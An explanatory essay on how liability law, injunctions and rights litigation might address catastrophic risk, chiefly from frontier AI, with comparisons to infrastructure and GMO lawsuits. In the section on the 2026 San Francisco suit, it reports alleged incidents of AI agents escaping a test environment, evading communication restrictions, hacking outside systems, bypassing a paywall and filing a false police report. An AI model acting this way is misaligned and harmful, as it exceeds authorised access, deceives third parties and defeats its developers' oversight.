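In 2024 Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed that if nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, courts should award them earlier, in cases about smaller accidents that the same conduct caused. These would be punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. American courts normally award them for malice or recklessness, but Weil would allow them without either if the defendant had created a risk too large to insure. He would also hold developers of advanced AI strictly liable and require them to carry insurance.

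In simplified form, the punitive damages for each accident would be

(*p* × *H*) / *n*,

where *p* is the chance that the developer's conduct would cause an uncompensable catastrophe, *H* is the value of the harm, and *n* is the number of smaller accidents that the developer could expect to pay for. Weil would also put more of the total on accidents that resemble the catastrophe, so that a developer who prevented them would be likely to prevent it too.

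Suppose a model has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone. If a court values eight billion lives at $10 million each, the harm is $80 quadrillion and the expected harm is $8 billion. If the developer can expect four smaller accidents, the court divides the $8 billion among them and awards $2 billion in punitive damages for each. For a cyberattack by a model that escaped its developer's control and caused $50 million of damage, the developer would pay $2.05 billion. A safety programme that halved the chance of extinction would save the developer $4 billion, so the developer should be willing to spend almost that much on it.

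The most obvious difficulty is estimating *p*. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 100,000, each accident costs $200 billion, and if it is 1 in 100, each costs $200 trillion. A jury would have to choose a figure after hearing experts whose estimates differ by even more than this factor of 1,000. At the higher figures, the punitive damages would bankrupt the company, so it again could not pay them in full. If such a company should not exist, as someone who believes those figures might argue, a ban would be simpler than waiting for it to have an accident.

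The US Constitution is a more immediate obstacle. In State Farm v Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court overturned $145 million in punitive damages added to $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. The award in the example is forty times the compensation. The Court has sometimes let juries consider harm that could have happened but did not. In 1993 it upheld $10 million in punitive damages for an actual loss of $19,000. But in Philip Morris v Williams (2007) it held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people who are not parties to the case. In the example, the claimant's own expected loss from a 1 in 10 million chance of death is one dollar, so almost all of the $2 billion is for the risk to other people.

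Weil's scheme also depends on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe. If the developer expects only a 10% chance of a single accident, the damages for that accident must be $80 billion. If a model behaved well until it was able to cause a catastrophe, there would be no earlier accident for which courts could award damages. The scheme looks more promising for pathogen research, since laboratory workers do get infected, and an infection that happens not to spread is a near miss for a pandemic. But American employees injured at work can usually claim only fixed benefits from their employer and cannot sue it for negligence, so many of the most informative cases would never reach a jury.

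### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule for AI and improve it. He objects to strict liability mainly because a developer would pay for all the harm its model does but not receive all the benefit. If a developer must pay whenever a user misuses a chatbot's answer about the safe dose of a common medicine, it will train the model to refuse too often. A subsidy for AI would not help, because the developer would still lose money on that answer.

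This argument is strongest for everyday uses. It is less persuasive for a model that can design a new pathogen, because the possible harm is enormous and few people need help designing one. Ramakrishnan replies that courts could not clearly define which abilities are abnormally dangerous. For example, a model that can find flaws in software helps both attackers and the people trying to fix those flaws. He thinks judges would end up asking whether releasing the model was justified, as they already do in negligence cases.

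He proposes two changes to negligence. The first is a malfunction doctrine, under which a jury could infer without further evidence that the developer was careless if its model clearly misbehaved, for instance by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Courts already allow a similar inference in accidents that rarely happen without negligence. The doctrine would help the victims of a model that escaped and attacked a hospital's computers. It would help much less if a terrorist asked for a pathogen and the model supplied it, because a model that does what its user asks has not obviously malfunctioned.

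The other change concerns victims who lose money or suffer distress without physical injury. If an AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer usually can't recover damages from the developer under existing negligence law, because the developer has no duty to prevent a purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan would give developers a duty to take care not to release a model that does what the law forbids people to do.

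Ramakrishnan and Weil disagree about whether negligence law can deal with a danger that can be neither predicted nor prevented. Weil argues that it cannot, because a court could not identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 case about a woman struck by a cricket ball, an English judge said that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". This reasoning seems right, but a jury applying it to AI would first have to decide how much risk was too much.

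Ramakrishnan points out that judges have often relaxed the rules on causation when victims could not otherwise win. In a 1998 case about a drug overdose, a federal appeals court let the finder of fact infer causation if a careless act had increased the chance of a particular kind of accident and that kind of accident then happened. Someone suing a developer that had skipped an important safety test could rely on the same reasoning.

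### How liability can discourage safety work

A developer that tests its model for dangerous abilities can later show the tests to a jury as proof of care. But if the tests found such abilities, the victim's lawyers can use the same documents to show that the developer knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan therefore fears that liability will discourage companies from investigating risks and publishing what they find. Makers of toxic chemicals faced similar incentives, but regulators can order them to test and report. He sees far less of this pressure on AI developers, even though everyone else relies on them for information about how dangerous the models are.

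Liability can also affect how a company releases a model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep records of what customers ask it to do. If the company instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can run a copy without the company having a record, so the victims of a cyberattack would struggle to prove which model the attacker had used. A developer that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to publish the weights, even though it can then neither monitor the model's use nor reverse the release. The risk that a jury will find this choice careless partly offsets that reason under negligence, but nothing offsets it under strict liability.

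Weil's scheme could give developers more reason not to test. A court would need to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and the developer's own evaluations would often be the best source, so a company that measured the danger carefully would be producing the evidence used to set its punishment. A court could presume a high risk when a company had not tested, but it would still have to decide how high.

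Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to the liability rules will remove these incentives, and that regulators or independent experts must be able to check a developer's safety work before anything goes wrong. Legislators could also keep some safety findings out of court, as they have for aviation, where litigants cannot use the official accident board's reports in a suit for damages. This lets airlines and manufacturers cooperate with investigators more freely. But the board investigates crashes itself, whereas a similar rule for AI companies' internal tests would deny people injured by those companies the best evidence of negligence.

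## Can a court freeze the development of frontier AI?

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to prevent the injury they fear most by ordering five companies to stop building more powerful AI models. The plaintiffs in Irreplaceable Education Fund v Anthropic are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, the consumer group that lost the tyre-pressure case. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence. The plaintiffs' lawyers include Platkin LLP, the firm of a former New Jersey attorney general, and a lawyer from LASST, which had argued for strict liability in pathogen research.

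The nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would forbid each company to develop or deploy any AI system more capable than its best one on the day the nonprofits sued. The second would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. Existing products could stay on sale.

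Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. The next day, Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported that no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

### Evidence from the companies themselves

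The complaint opens with the July escape from OpenAI's test environment and the hack of Hugging Face. The nonprofits allege that these involved hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and that OpenAI did not find out for days. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, adds that the agents had found ways to communicate with one another despite restrictions meant to prevent it.

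Two of the four smaller incidents involve OpenAI's agents, which allegedly tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government health database. In the other two, Anthropic's models allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. None of the four involves Google, Meta or SpaceX, so the nonprofits will need other evidence against those companies.

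The rest of the opening relies on executives' statements. In 2015 Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, said that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk of SpaceX compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". Two days before the lawsuit, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite.

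These statements help the nonprofits more than an outside expert's forecast would. Claimants can usually use an opponent's own words as evidence, and a company can hardly call a danger imaginary after its chief executive has estimated its probability. In the collider cases, by contrast, the defendants always said that their machine was safe. These statements are still guesses, though. Altman made his remark months before he helped to found OpenAI, and Amodei's "really, really badly" need not mean extinction. Companies also list remote dangers in documents for investors partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits.

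The nonprofits argue that the companies can't control systems they don't understand. Hetzscholdt objects that control and understanding are different things, since people use aircraft and medicines without being able to predict everything about them. That is true, but regulators make manufacturers test aircraft and medicines before the public uses them. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive but thinks the case for this particular injunction is much harder to make.

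### How a business statute could reach a catastrophe

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Courts read "unlawful" to cover violations of other laws, so almost any illegal act committed in the course of business also breaches this statute. The claimant doesn't need a right to sue under the other law. In Stop Youth Addiction v Lucky Stores (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private company sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal statute banning those sales gave private parties no right to sue.

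The nonprofits borrow the law of public nuisance. In California, a nuisance includes anything that is injurious to health or obstructs the free use of property. It is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, and maintaining one is a crime. The nonprofits say that the companies endanger public health and safety and interfere with property. Someone who sues directly over a public nuisance normally has to show a special injury, which is why the Covid-19 claimants in New York failed. The nonprofits could avoid that requirement because they are formally suing over an unlawful business practice.

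Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful. Two concern development: letting AI systems recursively improve themselves, and building AI that equals human intelligence or far exceeds it (superintelligence). The other three concern releasing systems that could cause a catastrophe, break into other people's computers or escape their developers' control.

The hacking is the easiest to fit into existing law, because unauthorised access to a computer is already a crime. But California's main hacking statute covers only knowing access, and the companies can reply that none of their people knew. No statute forbids developing superintelligence, so the nonprofits have to show that doing so is a nuisance or "unfair".

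California's appeals courts disagree about what "unfair" means. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others ask whether it conflicts with a policy found in a specific law. The first test suits the nonprofits better, but it would again require the judge to multiply an unknown probability by an enormous loss.

#### Why not claim a right to life?

The federal constitution mostly restrains governments, and the defendants are companies. After DeShaney, suing the government for failing to control the companies would be even less promising. California's constitution lists "pursuing and obtaining safety" among people's inalienable rights, and the state's Supreme Court held in 1994 that the right to privacy in the same sentence binds private organisations. But judges have not developed the right to safety in a similar way, so a plaintiff who relied on it would be asking for new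 constitutional law as well as a freeze.

The business statute allows courts to enjoin anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so a claimant can sue before the practice begins. A judge decides the case without a jury. State courts also do not have to follow the federal rules on standing, under which fear of a speculative future harm is not an injury.

Another advantage of an order against all five companies is that it could slow them all without any agreement between them. According to EconoTimes, the nonprofits argue that competition pushes each developer towards more capable systems. A company that stops alone may lose customers, while companies that agree to stop together risk breaking competition law. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of making such an agreement.

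The San Francisco plaintiffs rely on an established statute and claim a loss of their own. Their legal theory is much less ambitious than the new doctrines, such as standing for future people, that came up when John Bliss interviewed lawyers and other advocates working on existential risk. Those interviews are good evidence of what committed advocates hoped litigation could achieve, but they reveal little about how judges would respond.

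### Lost money or property

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are cautious about whether anyone can sue before an AI disaster happens. The nonprofits' first difficulty is showing that they have already lost something. Until 2004, anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public, and some lawyers did so to extract settlements from small businesses. Voters then changed the statute to require that a private claimant have "lost money or property" as a result of the challenged practice.

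The Irreplaceable Education Fund says it moved resources from other work to deal with the risks of AI. In California Medical Association v Aetna (2023), California's Supreme Court unanimously accepted a loss of this kind. Aetna, a health insurer, had threatened to drop doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association's staff spent at least 200 hours investigating the policy and advising doctors. The judges held that this time was valuable property, since the association would otherwise have used it for something else. But an organisation must be responding to a threat to its mission, and time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count.

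A federal court would probably have rejected the argument. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that medical groups opposed to an abortion drug could not gain standing by spending money to campaign against it.

Aetna helps the Irreplaceable Education Fund, but the doctors' association in that case was reacting to a policy already in force, while an organisation that prepares for superintelligence is reacting partly to something that does not yet exist. The fund's best reply is that it spent the money because of what the companies are doing now, including releasing agents that hack. It may then have to connect its spending to each of the five companies, which could be difficult for Meta and SpaceX. If it succeeds, its standing to sue over the risk of human extinction will rest on the staff time it spent.

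### What the legislature has already allowed

In Cel-Tech v Los Angeles Cellular (1999), shops that sold mobile phones complained that a network operator was selling phones below cost to attract subscribers. The California Supreme Court held that judges may not use the Unfair Competition Law to override the legislature if it has permitted certain conduct, or has considered a situation and decided that nobody should be able to sue.

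The companies will point to SB 53, in which the legislature considered catastrophic risk from frontier models and chose to make developers publish and follow safety frameworks. Rules for the careful development of such models make little sense if developing them is illegal.

The nonprofits can cite the same judgment in reply. The court wrote that failing to make something unlawful differs from making it lawful, and that only a law that clearly permits the conduct, or bars the lawsuit, protects a defendant. SB 53 imposes duties on developers but does neither of these things, so a developer that complies with it could still be liable for endangering the public.

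That answer seems right about the limit in Cel-Tech, but it may not be enough to win. A judge who accepts that SB 53 permits nothing can still see it as a sign of how far California's lawmakers wanted to go. They had tried to go further in 2024 by passing SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A court-ordered freeze would be stricter than the vetoed bill, which would have let developers release more capable models if the risk was reasonable.

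### A nuisance that has not happened yet

Judges can stop a nuisance before it does damage, but they usually want to be fairly sure that the damage will occur. The Illinois case of Village of Wilsonville v SCA Services (1981) is probably the most useful precedent for the nonprofits. A company had buried toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine. Experts testified that the ground was likely to sink, which could let the chemicals escape. The company argued that the site was safe and that no harm had occurred. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste.

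One of the judges, Howard Ryan, went further in a separate opinion, arguing that the more severe the possible harm, the lower the probability a claimant should have to show. On that view, a modest chance of human extinction could be enough. But he was writing only for himself and in another state, and the case concerned a site where engineers could examine the mine, whereas nobody can examine in the same way how today's models might lead to a catastrophe.

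California courts have used public nuisance to prevent future harm. In People v ConAgra (2017), an appeal court largely upheld an order that made three companies pay to deal with lead paint in old houses, so that it would not poison more children. The companies had promoted the paint decades earlier although they knew it was dangerous. The AI executives' warnings could similarly show what their companies knew. An AI case would differ, however, because the lead was already on the walls and doctors knew what it did to children.

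The nonprofits can avoid forecasting by relying on the hacks, which have already happened. This would make the nuisance easier to prove, but it would also make a freeze harder to justify, because a judge could address break-ins to websites by ordering the companies to isolate and monitor their agents. The nonprofits would have to show that nothing short of a limit on capability would work. They argue that no reliable method of control exists and that the danger grows as the models improve. The second claim is plausible for deliberate misuse, since a better model could give a terrorist better help. It is less certain for accidents, because a more capable model might also follow its instructions more reliably.

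California's rule on preliminary injunctions is more favorable to such a claim than the federal rule. Judges weigh the claimant's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer before trial, and a stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. The claimant still needs some possibility of winning, but a California judge can grant an injunction even if the disaster is unlikely, whereas a federal judge who follows *Winter* would have to refuse it.

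### Free speech

The companies could argue that a model's code and answers are speech, and that a ban on future models is a prior restraint, an order that suppresses speech before anyone has heard it. American judges very rarely allow such orders.

Courts have blocked publication about a catastrophic technology only once. In 1979 a federal judge, Robert Warren, stopped a magazine called *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear annihilation, while wrongly ruling for the government would only restrict the magazine's freedom to publish. Within months a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case. The ruling is a weaker precedent for freezing AI development than it may seem, because a federal statute specifically authorised injunctions to protect nuclear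 secrets and the article described a weapon that already existed.

The nonprofits' better reply is that they object to what the models do. In Universal City Studios v Corley (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. Similar reasoning could support a ban on a model that breaks into computers. It is less convincing for a general limit on capability, which would also prevent a model from becoming better at writing novels. The second order the nonprofits want, on autonomous research, is less vulnerable to the free speech objection because it concerns how a company organises its laboratory.

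### Could a judge police the limit?

A company that disobeys an injunction can be held in contempt of court, so the order has to make clear what it forbids. An order against developing "more capable" models would not be clear enough, because a new model might be better at programming and worse at chemistry. An existing model can also become more capable without retraining if a company gives it better software tools or more time to work on each problem.

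The limit would differ between companies, because it depends on the best system each had on 12 November. A company that was behind on that day would not be allowed to build a model as good as one its rival was already selling. This would protect whoever was ahead, which is a strange result under a law against unfair competition. A company's limit could also depend on an unreleased model that outsiders may know very little about.

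Instead of limiting capability directly, a court could forbid any training run that uses more than a fixed amount of computation. SB 53 already identifies frontier models by the computation used to train them, and auditors could check that much more easily than capability. But a developer with better algorithms could still build a more dangerous model within the limit, so the order would be clearer than a limit on capability but less effective.

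The ban on autonomous research raises a similar problem. An AI system that chooses experiments, runs them and trains its successor is plainly conducting autonomous research, but it is harder to classify work in which an engineer approves the system's suggestions all day. The court could require a person to authorise each experiment and keep a record, though that person might approve them all without review.

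California judges can decline to grant an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if it would draw them into complex policy or constant supervision. In Alvarado v Selma Convalescent Hospital (2007), an appeal court refused for this reason to enforce minimum nursing hours in care homes and left the matter to the state's health department. Counting nursing hours is much simpler than measuring the capability of an AI model. The nonprofits reply that the judges in Alvarado could leave the problem to an agency, whereas no California agency has the power to stop a dangerous model. They could also ask the court to appoint an expert to monitor the companies. Neither point gives the judge a workable definition, and the lack of one looks like the hardest obstacle for the first order.

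If a judge granted the freeze, it could take effect quickly. In California, an order that only forbids something normally stays in force during an appeal unless a higher court suspends it, which the companies would certainly ask it to do.

### Earlier attempts

In June 2023, sixteen anonymous plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to freeze the commercial development of OpenAI's products until the company had installed safeguards. They were suing OpenAI and Microsoft for collecting personal data from the internet, and they also warned that AI could cause the collapse of civilisation. They withdrew the case that September. In May 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a similar complaint, Cousart v OpenAI, and criticised the lawyers for filling it with policy grievances that a federal court could not resolve.

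A resident of Hawaii brought a claim closer to the one in San Francisco. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he wrote that he was suing for failure to warn, negligent design and public nuisance, and argued that releasing increasingly capable systems without adequate safety measures interferes with public rights in Hawaii. He also relied on recent Ninth Circuit rulings that technology companies can be liable for defective design. The best known of these, Lemmon v Snap (2021), concerned young men who died in a car crash while using a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. That ruling helps people who have already been injured, so it gives little support to a suit meant to prevent injury.

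State governments have since asked for narrower orders, and they do not have to show that they lost money or property. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 under its consumer protection statute, and the Florida Department of Legal Affairs also asked the court to abate "a dangerous public nuisance". The case moved to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

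On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI and Altman had publicly endorsed such limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Uthmeier also wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal. After the filing, OpenAI's spokesman said that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that rules should apply to the whole industry rather than to one company.

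Florida's request is easier to grant than the nonprofits' because the judge would not have to measure capability. The court could check whether an independent body had reviewed a model, and development could continue if it had. Someone would still have to decide which reviewers are independent and what they must look for.

Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to its users. Claims Journal reports that they want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model is aligned, so the order would be a ban on developing such models if a court took the word "ensure" literally.

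## Do open-ended rights invite lawsuits against development?

The nonprofits in San Francisco say openly that they want AI companies to stop building more capable models. Sabs, the forum commenter who imagined residents delaying a British chip factory, was worried about people who hide their motives. Residents who dislike the lorries could sue, saying that they fear human extinction, and the delay could harm the factory even if they lost. Banks may refuse to lend while a lawsuit is pending, supply contracts expire, and a factory that opens five years late may make chips that nobody wants. A vague right makes this tactic easier, because a judge can't quickly dismiss a claim if no court has yet decided what the right forbids.

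Delay has ended at least one large project. Cape Wind, a company, planned to build 130 wind turbines off the coast of Massachusetts. Its opponents, some of whom owned houses overlooking the site, filed about two dozen legal challenges and lost nearly all of them. The billionaire William Koch, who funded much of the opposition, said that delay was one of his strategies. In January 2015, the two utilities that had agreed to buy most of the electricity cancelled their contracts because Cape Wind had missed its deadlines for raising money and starting construction, and the company later abandoned the project.

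In the same forum thread, Ramiro partly agreed with Tom Henry that adding more rights could weaken all of them, and thought the UN should be much more specific about what counts as a violation.

### What made American highways expensive

To show that environmental review had made American highways expensive, Sabs linked to an early version of *Infrastructure Costs* (Brooks and Liscow, 2021). *Infrastructure Costs* compares each state's spending on new Interstate highways since 1956 with the miles that opened. Interstates are good for this comparison because federal standards kept them fairly uniform and officials had chosen most of the routes before construction began. After inflation, a mile cost about three times as much in the 1980s as in the early 1960s. As far as the geographical data can show, the states had not simply left the hardest miles until last. The prices of labour and materials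 had also hardly risen.

Rising incomes and house prices statistically account for 53% of the increase, which is roughly what Ramiro pointed out in reply to Sabs. Brooks and Liscow also consider "citizen voice", their term for the statutes, court rulings and campaign groups that gave people more influence over public works from the late 1960s. One of their measures is the number of court cases per person in each state that contain the phrase "land use". This measure alone accounts for 38% of the increase, although they give the figure as about a quarter in their introduction. Adding it to income and house prices raises the total only from 53% to 65%, so most of what the lawsuits seem to explain could equally be an effect of wealth.

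Lawsuits may still have contributed to the higher spending. Higher-income states did not spend significantly more per mile of road before 1970, but they did afterwards. Perhaps richer residents had always wanted quieter and prettier roads, and only then gained the legal tools to get them.

Brooks and Liscow illustrate this with Interstate 696 in suburban Detroit. The state built one section in the 1960s with little resistance. A later section, which would have divided a largely Jewish community, cost three times as much. After decades of opposition, including lawsuits, the state agreed to sink the road below ground level, build three 700-foot plazas over it, put up noise walls and hire a rabbi as a consultant.

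They think concessions like these raised costs much more than legal fees or environmental studies did. They can't tell whether the money was wasted, since a noise wall is expensive but also valuable to the people living behind it. They also describe their discussion of citizen voice as speculative. But if they are correct, a new right would have much of its effect before anyone sued. A developer who feared a lawsuit about human extinction might offer the neighbours a park, which would not make AI safer.

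### How often opponents sue, and how often they win

Studies disagree about how common lawsuits are under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the American statute that Wagner and Sancho used against the collider. Ruple (2020), in *Measuring the Burden*, reviewed thirteen years of government data and found that opponents challenged only about one in 450 NEPA decisions in court. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson, quoted in The Smokey Wire's *High Litigation Rates for Energy Projects* (2023), object that this kind of calculation divides the hundred or so cases filed each year by a total that includes vast numbers of routine decisions. They counted only large energy and transport projects that needed a full environmental study, and found that 28% of these faced lawsuits.

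Both figures can be right, because opponents rarely sue over small projects. Developers of large projects have good reason to expect a lawsuit. In Britain, the government said in January 2025 that opponents had gone to court over 58% of its decisions on major infrastructure, and that each case took about a year and a half.

The largest collection of American rulings here is *The Procedural Hangover*, which covers more than 1,400 cases and comes from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants to loosen environmental review. The institute found that the median project spent a year and seven months in court, while 7% spent more than six years. Judges found a legal flaw and told the agency to revise its analysis in only 26% of rulings. Environmental organisations were involved in 75% of the judgments, and a single organisation appeared in 28% of the rulings on energy projects. Many of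 these lawsuits therefore come from experienced campaigners with a known agenda, and relatively few from neighbours like those in Sabs's story.

The Breakthrough Institute's main example is a plan to reduce wildfire risk on about 7,000 acres of forest in northern California. An environmental group sued in 2013, fearing for the northern spotted owl's habitat. In 2017 a judge found that the Forest Service had not studied the owl adequately and stopped the project. The Forest Service corrected the study, the judge lifted the order in 2018, and the group lost its appeal in 2019. In 2020, before the work had properly begun, the largest fire in California's history burned the whole area. The institute calls the case a story of obstruction, although the group was right about the study, and admits that nobody can tell how much the delay contributed to the fire.

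The law professor Eric Biber criticises the institute's method in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025). The data omit lawsuits that ended without a published ruling. Those lawsuits probably finished sooner, so the true median may be shorter. He also points out that a low success rate does not show that most claims are frivolous, because judging the merits of lawsuits from win rates requires much more information, such as the cost of suing. Nobody has counted the projects that agencies improved, or that developers never proposed, because they expected a lawsuit.

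Lawsuits are also only one source of delay. Resources for the Future's *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects* found that about 60% of the American projects in its sample completed their full environmental study within two years, but that developers then faced other long waits before the projects could operate.

These studies support Sabs's important point that an unsuccessful lawsuit can take years. They are weaker evidence about constitutional rights, because NEPA works very differently. It requires an agency to write a document about a project's effects, which an opponent's lawyer can search for omissions. A right to life provides no such document, so it might attract fewer lawsuits, since claimants would have less idea how to win. But a successful claim could do more damage, because a judge could forbid the project, whereas under NEPA an agency can go ahead once it has fixed its document.

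### Golden Rice and the writ of kalikasan

The Philippines comes closest to what Sabs feared, because people there can enforce an open-ended constitutional right through a procedure the Supreme Court designed to be easy to use. The right is to a "balanced and healthful ecology". Since 2010, campaigners have been able to ask the Supreme Court directly for a writ of kalikasan (the Filipino word for nature) if environmental damage threatens people in at least two cities or provinces. They pay no filing fee and can sue on other people's behalf. If the science is uncertain, judges must give the constitutional right the benefit of the doubt under the court's rules.

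In April 2012 Greenpeace, a network of farmers and scientists called MASIPAG, and others used this procedure to challenge field trials of a genetically modified eggplant. The University of the Philippines Los Baños was testing the plant, which contains a bacterial protein that kills an insect pest. The Court of Appeals ordered the trials to stop in 2013, and in December 2015 the Supreme Court agreed. It also struck down the government's rules on genetically modified crops and suspended all new applications to test, grow or import them until officials wrote better rules.

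Less than eight months later, the Supreme Court set aside its own decision. In *International Service for the Acquisition of Agri-Biotech Applications v. Greenpeace Southeast Asia* (Supreme Court of the Philippines, 2016), it explained that the trials had finished and their permits had expired before the Court of Appeals ruled, so there was nothing left to stop. It now called any future threat "more imagined than real" and said that ruling on it would hinder research.

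By then the government had replaced its rules. Ramiro had argued on the forum that regulation often follows a court's recognition of a right, and here it did. The new rules required officials to publish permits online and barred the scientists who reviewed an application from working for any company with an application pending. They also required the committee that assessed each field trial to include an elected local official.

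#### The second case

Many of the same campaigners sued again in October 2022, the day before the university received a permit to grow the eggplant commercially. This time they also challenged Golden Rice, a rice engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A severe shortage of vitamin A can blind or kill children. PhilRice, the government institute that developed the crop with international partners, says regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States found it safe in 2018. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial growing.

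The campaigners won in April 2024. *CA halts planting of Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* (2024) reported that they had persuaded the Court of Appeals that harm was scientifically plausible but uncertain. The judges thought this was enough to apply the precautionary principle.

In *MASIPAG v. Secretary of the Department of Agriculture* (Philippine Court of Appeals, 2024), the judges also criticised the regulators. Officials monitored whether insects were becoming resistant to the eggplant, but had no system for detecting harm to people who ate either crop, relying instead on scientific papers and complaints. An expert replied that it makes no sense to monitor a danger that risk assessors have ruled out. That is reasonable if the assessors are right, but nobody would be looking for the harm if they were wrong.

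The judges also made a much smaller criticism, about PhilRice's committee for a field trial in the province of Isabela. The rules required an elected local official on the committee, but no member was serving in that capacity when PhilRice applied in 2017. One member was an elected village councillor, but she had signed as president of a federation of rural clubs. PhilRice changed the committee in 2019, about two months after it received the permit. The judges held that this was too late, so both the field trial permit and the commercial permit that depended on it were invalid. The government had added the requirement for an elected official after the first lawsuit, and it helped to defeat Golden Rice in the second.

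The Court of Appeals revoked the commercial permit for Golden Rice and stopped the university from growing the eggplant until the government proved that both crops were safe. It also blocked all new applications involving genetically modified organisms, even for contained research, until officials strengthened their monitoring and risk assessment. The agricultural division of the country's science academy complained in *766 more national scientists, academicians and top scientists signed* (NAST PHL, 2024) that the decision was delaying both crops unnecessarily.

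The Court of Appeals modified its decision in August 2024, and PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. In December 2025, Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and that neither crop could go ahead. The wider block on applications has not lasted, and in April 2026 officials approved another genetically modified rice, with extra iron and zinc, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reported that MASIPAG wants the government to suspend that rice too.

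ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology and was a party to the first eggplant case, has also been organising events for Filipino judges. In autumn 2026, it and an industry association held a seminar and a visit to a seed plant, whose participants included representatives of the two courts that have heard these cases. Judges who rule on biotechnology should learn about it, but preferably from organisations that have not been parties to the cases.

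#### What the Philippine cases show about rights

This is the best evidence for Sabs's objection. Campaigners have been suing since 2012, no judge has found that either crop harmed anyone, and a defect in one committee was part of the reason a nutrition programme lost its permit. "Plausible but uncertain" describes the dangers of almost any new technology. The judges had a good point about monitoring, but they could have ordered the government to monitor consumers without revoking the permit.

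However, the writ has not stopped genetically modified farming in general. According to Manila Bulletin, Filipino farmers were growing modified corn on 741,000 hectares in 2025, and the government had approved 225 modified crop varieties for food, feed, processing or planting. India's Supreme Court also considered an open-ended right in the Kudankulam case, and it let the reactor start. The different outcomes seem to result more from the Philippine rule on uncertainty, which lets a claimant win without showing that harm is likely, than from the wording of the right.

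### State constitutions and data centres

American judges have usually read constitutional rights to a clean environment much more narrowly. Pennsylvania adopted one in 1971. Two years later, a court allowed the state to widen a road through a historic common in Wilkes-Barre, and set a test so easy for the government to pass that the right stopped very little for the next forty years. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court revived the right in 2013, when it struck down parts of a law that forced towns to accept gas drilling, and abandoned the 1973 test in 2017.

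New York voters added a right to clean air, clean water and a healthful environment to the state constitution in 2021. In 2023 a judge rejected an attempt to use it against residential towers in Manhattan. In 2024 an appeal court held that people living near a landfill could not use it to force the state to act against the landfill's private owner. Judges in both states seem to have worried about the consequences of letting anyone use a broad right to stop any project.

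Pennsylvania's experience gives Tom Henry's worry some support, though not quite in the way he expected. Judges there faced a right that could have stopped every new road, and they weakened it in all cases, including those where the environmental threat was serious. Courts could do the same to a right to protection from catastrophic risk if its first important case were about a chip factory.

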